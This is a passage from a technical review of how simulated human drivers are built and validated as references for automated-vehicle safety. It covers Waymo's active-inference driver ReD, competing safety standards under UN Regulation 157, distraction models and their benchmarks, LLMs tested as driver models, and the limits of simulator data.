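NIEON chooses one manoeuvre and carries it out, and people have to annotate when each conflict became surprising. Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, doesn't need the annotation and can switch to another manoeuvre partway through. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo and the other three for Delft University of Technology.

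At each step, the simulated driver does the following:

1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from the size and looming of its image. It cannot see looming below a certain threshold, so it notices a distant car's braking late.
2. It imagines many paths that the other car could take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Once the other car has broken a rule, the driver stops assuming that it will behave.
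3. It adds up surprise, measured by how badly its current plan now seems likely to turn out.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans for braking and steering, and picks the best. Moving from accelerator to brake takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second with a headway of 1.5 seconds when the lead car braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals. The mechanism produces this total of 1.4 seconds, which would change with a different gap.

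Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. When a car ahead braked, the model's response times rose with headway, much as people's do in experiments. For an oncoming car that swerved into the driver's lane, they used recordings from a simulator in Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers for each of three angles at which the car came across. At the middle angle, most of the drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs.

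The researchers had tuned the model by hand to those two kinds of conflict, so the third is the better test. It came from a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the driver's path without giving way. With no further tuning, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, and it crashed often in the version of the scenario where most people crashed. This is much stronger evidence than there is for either of the regulation's models. However, it covers only one other vehicle at a time, which never reacts to the driver, and the researchers wrote the relevant traffic rules separately for each scenario.

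About a tenth of the people in the harder Canadian version crashed without visibly reacting. Schumann and colleagues suspect distraction, which their model leaves out. That omission is deliberate for a reference driver, but it also means the model should crash slightly less often than a group of real people, and it did.

The model's success at reproducing human crashes may be a problem when it is used as a standard. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the intermediate swerve scenario fell from 82% to 52%. When they removed its uncertainty about where the other car would go, it avoided every crash in both the swerve and the turning scenarios. Both changes improved its driving but made it less like a human driver. Waymo describes ReD as careful and competent, but using a model tuned to match ordinary attentive people as the standard will excuse an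 automated car from crashes that those people have.

### Attentive, average or best achievable

Different standards can give opposite verdicts on the same crash. The table shows the results of applying five standards to the cut-in, in which the other car was 21 metres ahead when it started to drift across.

| Standard | Starting gap needed | Verdict on a crash from 21 m |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 8 m/s² from the first sideways movement | 6 m | Avoidable |
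| Regulation's anticipating model | 18 m | Avoidable |
| Regulation's binding cut-in rule | 23 m | Avoidance not required |
| Regulation's fixed-delay model | 25 m | Unavoidable |
| Fixed-delay model, delayed one second more by a phone | 35 m | Unavoidable |

Regulation 157 adopts the attentive standard by defining unreasonable risk as any overall risk greater than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The standard is attractive because nobody would accept human distraction, such as texting, as an excuse for a machine that cannot text. But the driver is hypothetical, so researchers have to decide how quick and skilful the driver would be. Scanlon and colleagues say that no always-attentive driver like NIEON exists in the human population.

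An average-driver standard avoids that decision by using real crash rates, lapses included, but it can only be applied to a large number of crashes, not to a single one. In an invented example, the cut-in starts from 30 metres, and 5% of drivers are distracted enough to brake at least 0.6 seconds late. The fixed-delay model never crashes from that distance, but those 5% do. An automated car that crashed in 2% of such cut-ins would be safer than the average driver but would fail the attentive-driver standard. Keeping it off the road would lead to more deaths if it would otherwise have replaced average drivers, but approving it would mean accepting crashes that any driver watching the road would have avoided.

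Removing the lapses from real crash data is also complicated. Scanlon and colleagues cite work by Flannagan and colleagues, who found that drivers not using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting, so a crash rate for driving without phones is not the rate for attentive driving.

The best-achievable standard is based only on what is physically possible. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving software reacts to sudden hazards, classes a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 metres per second squared would prevent it. In the hardest setting, with the hazard half a second ahead, 22% of cases in one dataset and 28% in another counted as unavoidable. Under Regulation 157, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that people could not, so holding them to human limits seems too lenient where braking alone is enough. Swerving is different,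 because the best manoeuvre may be obvious only afterwards. In the Leeds scenario, an early swerve avoids the oncoming car if that car keeps coming across, but could cause a collision if it turns back.

There is a good case for applying both the attentive and average standards when approving a particular system, because they test different things. Comparison with a reference driver can show that a car responds badly to a cut-in before it is on sale, but only crash records can show whether it gets into too many cut-ins. In April 2026 OICA, the international carmakers' association, proposed changes to the reporting rules in Regulation 157. *UN R157* (2026) would have approval authorities share information about remedial action after incidents within 14 days.

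Researchers are also moving away from a single reference driver. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that the EU-funded BERTHA project has developed driver models meant to represent the diversity of human driving. With a realistic range of attentive drivers, a regulator could specify what share of them a self-driving car must match, instead of leaving that choice implicit in a 0.75-second delay.

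## Testing simulated drivers against real ones

Olleja and colleagues compared one of the regulation's model drivers with recordings of real drivers in the same situations and found that the model brakes late. Researchers have mostly used easier tests for models of distracted drivers. Roughly from easiest to hardest, they can test whether the simulated driving looks distracted to other people, whether it resembles recorded traffic, whether response times are right, whether crashes are as common as they should be, and whether the model predicts how people will react to a system they have never used. A model that passes one of these tests can still fail the next.

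### Does the driving look distracted?

Gopinath and colleagues gave HMIway-env the easiest test. They showed eight short videos to 500 people with US driving licences, recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. The videos showed cars from above as rectangles, with a grey dot on the one to watch. After each video, viewers rated on four-point scales how distracted and risky the driver seemed, and how safe they would feel as a passenger.

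The videos combined two levels of caution with four values of $\beta$, the chance that an attentive driver becomes distracted at the next step. The table gives the average distraction ratings, where 1 means "not at all distracted" and 4 means "very distracted".

| $\beta$ | Less cautious driver | More cautious driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 3.23 |
| 0.4 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| 0.6 | 3.37 | 3.14 |

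Gopinath and colleagues write that perceived distraction increases with $\beta$, which is true of the average across the two drivers (1.87, 2.37, 3.08 and 3.26) but not of either driver alone. The less cautious driver looked more distracted at $\beta = 0$, where an attentive driver never becomes distracted, than at 0.2. The more cautious driver looked most distracted at 0.2.

The problem is that each combination of settings had only one video, so nobody can separate the effect of the settings from whatever happened to occur in that clip. The researchers noticed this in the video of the more cautious driver at $\beta = 0.2$. The driver left plenty of space but did something during a lane change that made viewers rate the clip as one of the riskiest. Another run with the same settings might have contained no lane change. Too few viewers can't be the problem, because with 500 of them each average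 is uncertain by only about 0.1. The researchers would have learned much more from the same number of ratings by showing 50 clips per combination to ten people each.

It is also unclear whether viewers were judging distraction or just bad driving. Across seven of the eight videos, the drivers rated more distracted were almost always rated more dangerous too. The exception is the more cautious driver at $\beta = 0.4$, whom viewers rated as clearly distracted (3.14) but also as the second-safest of the eight. Viewers may have seen the distraction in that clip as harmless, or the table may contain a mistake.

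Even a perfectly steady rise would only show that the model matches people's idea of a distracted driver, because none of the videos showed a real one. A much better test of realism would have been to mix in clips reconstructed from recordings of people on their phones and ask viewers to tell them from the simulated ones. One survey question came closer to this, on how similar the driving was to the viewer's own, but the paper gives no results for it.

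### Recognising distraction in recorded traffic

Li and colleagues compared HDSim's background drivers with real traffic. They asked five people with two to three years' driving experience to label 3,901 recorded vehicle paths from the public INTERACTION dataset as aggressive, cautious, fatigued or distracted. They then trained three standard classifiers on those labels and tested whether the classifiers could recognise the same styles in HDSim's traffic, using 900 simulated paths per style.

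The score is F1, which combines two kinds of error, missing a distracted driver and calling another driver distracted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of distracted drivers correctly recognised, $FP$ is the number of other drivers wrongly called distracted, and $FN$ is the number of distracted drivers missed. The table shows averages across the three classifiers. ProSim is an earlier simulator that follows written instructions. CARLA's own settings cover only two of the styles.

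| Style | CARLA | ProSim | HDSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 82.6% | 86.5% | 97.8% |
| Cautious | 66.7% | 88.3% | 98.1% |
| Fatigued | – | 53.5% | 72.7% |
| Distracted | – | 0% | 45.0% |

The classifiers scored 45% on HDSim's distracted style, against the 25% expected from guessing at random among four equally common styles, so the distracted driving was partly distinguishable from the rest. If they missed as many distracted drivers as they falsely identified, they recognised 405 of the 900 distracted drivers and wrongly labelled 495 drivers of other styles as distracted. Li and colleagues report that HDSim leads ProSim by an average of 21.3 percentage points, but more than half of that lead comes from the distracted style, on which ProSim scored zero.

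The score may be low because HDSim's distracted drivers behave unlike real ones, or because the labels are wrong. The labels seem a likely cause, since the five annotators judged vehicle paths and couldn't know who was on the phone. A driver who glances at a screen on a clear road follows the same path as one who doesn't. In effect, the classifiers learned what five people think distraction looks like from outside, which makes this test more like the HMIway-env survey than it first appears.

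A higher score would not necessarily mean more realistic driving, because exaggerating a style makes it easier to recognise. A score of 98% for aggressive drivers could come from an accurate imitation or an exaggerated one. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing the spread of the simulated drivers' speeds, accelerations and changes of direction with that of the labelled real drivers. Of the four styles, distracted driving appears to have had the largest mismatch in average speed.

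### What the realism benchmarks measure

Traffic simulators that learn from recordings have public benchmarks, but these were not designed to test distraction. The best known is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for models that control simulated road users. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReactSim-Bench* that the model takes over every vehicle in a recorded scene, including the self-driving car, and continues the scene several times. Its score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the spread of behaviour across those simulations.

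Leaving distraction out of a model would barely lower its score on such a test. If drivers send 1.6 texts an hour, as in the phone records from US drivers, and each takes 10 seconds, only 0.8% of eight-second runs would overlap with a text. In most of those runs, the car would carry on as normal.

The test can also miss false lapses. Simulated drivers of this kind plan several steps ahead and take in no new information until they plan again. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work found that models scored better on Waymo's challenge when they planned less than once every two seconds, and the rules now require them to plan more than once a second. Simulated drivers that took in nothing new for over two seconds at a time were therefore scored as more realistic than those that updated more often. This happened because the model controls every vehicle, so it already has the others' planned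 movements and new observations add little.

*ReactSim-Bench* removes this advantage by taking the self-driving car out of the model's control. Zhang and colleagues built 2,636 scenes in which that car departs from the recording, for instance by stopping or turning differently. The surrounding drivers have eight seconds to respond. If they repeat their recorded movements, at least one collides with the self-driving car in 83% of the scenes. The main score is the average number of surrounding drivers who cause a collision with the self-driving car.

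| Model | Collisions per scene, model controls every vehicle | Collisions per scene, self-driving car departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All three learned models cause 11 to 15 times as many collisions once they have to respond to a car they do not control. The left-hand column is a fairly direct measure of how well the models reproduce recordings, but it is weak evidence of how they react to surprises.

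This benchmark can detect lapses that real drivers wouldn't have. When Zhang and colleagues made the models plan less often, so that they went longer without seeing the self-driving car, collisions generally rose. But the benchmark can't detect when a model lacks the lapses real drivers do have, because it always scores fewer collisions as better. A simulated driver who is never distracted gets the best score, and one who texts as often as real people do scores worse. Rewarding a collision rate close to the human one could correct this, but nobody knows that rate for these scenes, because the self-driving car's movements in them never happened.

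### Right on average, wrong on crashes

These tests can differ widely, as a study of language models as drivers shows. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, used a merging task for which they already had human data. In the human trials, two people in linked simulators approached the point where their lanes joined, with no rule about who should go first. They saw the road from above and controlled only their speed. The researchers then replaced both people with copies of a language model, which received the positions and speeds once a second and replied with a plan for the next four seconds.

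| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 3.84 m | 9.28 m |
| Average change from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 0.70 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.8% | 25.5% | 0% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human gap to within a centimetre but crashed nine times as often. Both can be true because the average gap excludes trials that ended in a collision. OpenAI's o3 kept more than twice the human gap and never crashed. At the human crash rate, it would have had about three collisions in its 110 trials, with about a 4% chance of none, so its crash rate may not be very far from the human one. A researcher choosing the model with the most human-like average gap would have picked Gemini, whose crash rate was much further from the human one.

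Gemini also got the effect of starting speed backwards. For the same projected lead at the merge, a higher starting speed made people less likely to go first but made Gemini more likely to. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but averages over successful trials would be just as uninformative about them.

The researchers also tried removing parts of the prompt. Without the instruction to drive like a human, Gemini's collision rate fell from 25.5% to 14.5%. The shorter test had only 55 trials, so the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that asking a model to behave like a person doesn't guarantee that it will.

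### Matching response times

A match on average response time can be misleading in the same way. Suppose real drivers' response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail, with an average of one second and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. A programmer models them with a normal distribution that has the same average and standard deviation. If the car ahead brakes to a stop at a two-second headway and both cars brake equally hard, only drivers who take longer than two seconds to respond will crash.

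| Distribution of response times | Share of drivers who crash |
|---|---|
| Log-normal (the real drivers) | 1 in 165 |
| Normal (the simulated ones) | 1 in 2,300 |

The simulated drivers would pass any test based on the average or spread of response times and still have only one-fourteenth as many crashes as they should. Comparing the slowest few per cent of responses would reveal the difference, but this requires far more recorded responses than comparing averages does. Distraction makes the problem worse because it probably produces many of the slowest responses.

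Drivers sometimes swerve as well as brake, so a model that gets every braking time right will still predict the wrong crashes if it doesn't simulate swerving.

### Re-running the same near-misses

Weber, Eckstein and colleagues compared crashes in *Towards Modeling Driver Performance within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference*. They put 24 people in a driving simulator surrounded by a screen, where they followed a car along a city street at 50 km/h. At a junction, another car suddenly came out from behind a parked vehicle on the right and crossed their path. The participants had either 2.11 or 1.44 seconds before reaching the point of conflict. The longer time was just enough for a driver who took 1.34 seconds to respond and then braked very hard. The shorter time left half as long to respond.

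The timing of the other car also varied. If nobody reacted, either the fronts of the two cars would meet, or the participant would hit the side of the other car near its rear. In the second case, slowing down a little could let the other car pass.

Participants mostly braked, but in 29 of the 96 drives they steered as well or instead. When the fronts of the two cars were on course to collide, participants steered left 16 times and right four times. The other car was also heading left, so steering that way can take the driver back into its path.

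The researchers wrote a program to simulate these reactions. It picks each type of reaction with the same frequency as in the experiment, then draws a response time and a braking or steering strength from distributions fitted to the same drives. They ran it 100 times in each of the four situations.

| Time available, and what would meet | People who crashed | Simulated drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
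| 2.11 s, fronts | 37.5% | 50% |
| 1.44 s, fronts | 100% | 96% |
| 2.11 s, front and rear side | 20.8% | 12% |
| 1.44 s, front and rear side | 91.7% | 86% |

The agreement is reasonable, but 24 people are too few for a strict test. Nine of them crashed in the first situation, which is consistent with a true crash rate of about 21% to 57%. The model's prediction of 50% falls within that range, but so would a prediction of 25%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 360 people. If researchers only check that the model and the people do not differ significantly, the test is easiest to pass when the study is small. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the real difference is smaller.

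The more serious weakness is that the model's reaction types, response times and braking strengths all came from the same drives it was compared with, so it would be expected to crash about as often as the real drivers. The comparison mainly shows that little was lost when the researchers reduced the drives to a set of distributions. Their own procedure recommends separate test data, which they did not have.

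New situations would be harder for the model. At 1.75 seconds, for instance, a driver who brakes just as hard has to respond within about 0.98 seconds. The program would estimate response times by drawing a straight line between the two timings it already has, but earlier experiments suggest that people's reactions don't change that smoothly. In one that Weber and colleagues cite, drivers braked less often as the situation became more urgent, then more often again when it became very urgent. New drivers would also be a hard test. Dutruel found that a fitted distraction model lost its advantage when applied to them. The hardest test is a different kind of conflict, like the turning car that Schumann and colleagues used to check their simulated attentive driver.

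None of the 24 participants was distracted, so the experiment didn't test whether the model simulates lapses of attention accurately. Repeating the experiment with a phone task would be a natural next step, provided the researchers predicted the crash rates before collecting the data.

### Reproducing crashes on real roads

To simulate crashes on the road, a model has to produce the dangerous situation as well as the driver's response to it. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, built such a model for rear-end crashes, in which the causes include glances away from the road, short headways and weak braking. They wanted to evaluate the systems in some cars that watch the driver and sound a warning after a long glance away. A simulation can show whether these warnings prevent crashes only if its drivers crash because they look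 away, and the paper notes that few models include such crashes.

It is difficult to find suitable real crashes to compare with simulated ones. A simulation includes every crash, however minor, while a crash database usually contains only those that someone reported or that triggered a sensor. The study's findings point to this selection bias as a potential problem, according to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. If simulated crashes are milder than recorded ones, the driver model may be wrong, or the mild crashes may be missing from the records.

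Researchers can adjust for this by giving some simulated crashes more weight than others. *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* weights a set of simulated rear-end crashes in this way and compares it with the combined crash data used to build it, on measures including how much each car's speed changed in the impact. The result is useful for anyone who needs a realistic collection of crashes, but it is weaker evidence about the simulated driver, because the right weights can make the set match the data even if the driver crashes for the wrong reasons.

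### Predicting how people react to a new system

A model can produce the right number of crashes and still be wrong about what would prevent them. Suppose two simulated drivers each crash in 10% of braking events, one because he is looking at his phone and the other because he underestimates how hard the car ahead is braking, even though he is watching the road. An alert that makes drivers look up at once would prevent all of the first driver's crashes and none of the second's. A carmaker could not tell from crash records alone which model is right. The SHRP 2 replays showed how much the choice of driver model can matter.

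The direct way to test simulated drivers is to train an assistance system on them and then let people drive with it. Gopinath and colleagues did not do this with their alert system, and DeCastro and colleagues tested their system only on more simulated drivers. Such trials seem scarce, at least for distraction. The nearest equivalent from the same group is the yellow-light experiment by Sumner and colleagues, but it used software trained on real drivers.

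Outside driving, Strouse and colleagues trained software to work with people by having it practise with a wide variety of simulated partners instead of collecting human data. Gopinath and colleagues cite this work but object that variety alone ignores specific features of human behaviour, which matter when safety is at stake. The objection is fair, but it also applies to HMIway-env until somebody measures those features.

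A simple trial would be enough. Volunteers in a driving simulator could do a phone task under three conditions: with the trained alert system, with a simple rule that sounds an alert after two seconds of looking away, and with no alerts. Before testing the volunteers, the researchers would record what the simulated drivers did under the same conditions. Real people would probably respond more slowly than HMIway-env's drivers and tire of the alerts, but the simulation could still be useful if it ranked the three conditions in the right order.

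The important comparison is between the trained system and the simple rule. If the rule works as well, training on simulated drivers has added nothing beyond what a designer could quickly write by hand.

### How far to trust the human data

Many of these comparisons use people in driving simulators, who may not behave as they would on a road. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if people produce the same values in it as on the road. It has relative validity if the values differ but a change, such as picking up a phone, has an effect in the same direction and of similar size.

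Relative validity is enough for ranking phone tasks but not for predicting crashes. Suppose drivers respond after 0.8 seconds in a simulator, or 1.4 seconds when they are on the phone, and the same drivers take 1.0 and 1.6 seconds on a road. The phone adds 0.6 seconds in both places. In the two-car example, with a 1.5-second headway at 25 metres per second, a driver on the phone stops 2.5 metres behind the car ahead if we use the simulator response time, but hits it at about 20 km/h if we use the road response time. A programmer could reasonably take the added delay from the simulator, but should take the basic response time from road recordings.

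Making a simulator more realistic does not ensure that people drive in it as they would on the road. Azimi and Tavakoli (2025), in *Simulation for All*, use "fidelity" to mean how closely a simulator reproduces real conditions, including the mental demands on the driver as well as the picture and the motion. They warn that scripted traffic, which doesn't respond to people as other drivers would, can produce findings that don't carry over to real roads. Even the best simulator leaves out the risk of injury, which may be the main reason people don't read long messages while driving at speed.

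A simulator therefore needs checking separately for each behaviour, because people may drive at realistic speeds in it but still direct their glances differently than they would on the road. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon published a systematic review of such checks in 2019, which Gopinath and colleagues cite. The most convincing design has the same people do the same task in the simulator and in a real car, as Pekkanen and colleagues did with their virtual-reality and runway experiments.

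Some problems come from the experiment's design rather than the rig. Participants in Weber and colleagues' study met a crossing car in each of five drives of three to five minutes each, or roughly one emergency every four minutes. The researchers had one of the five cars come from the left to make the others less predictable, but by the third or fourth drive most people must have been expecting something to happen. Using only each person's first emergency would remove this effect but leave about six people per situation, so one crash would change the crash rate by about 17 percentage points.

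Participants usually do a phone task when the researcher tells them to, so the experiment cannot show when they would have chosen to do it. Asking people to drive as usual and decide for themselves when to answer a message would give better data on timing, but the events would be fewer and harder to compare.

Several of these studies drew their data from young adults, including the Queensland phone-call study and Sun and colleagues' takeover study. Weber and colleagues' 24 participants had an average age of 27, the oldest was 37, and only three were women. Because of the pandemic, all of them worked at the institute that ran the study. Older drivers kept longer gaps and responded later in two of the studies that Engström analysed, so a model fitted to young adults is likely to follow too closely and react too quickly to represent much of the population. Weber and colleagues say that their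 values cannot serve as a general reference for this reason, though they expect the structure of their model to hold for other drivers.
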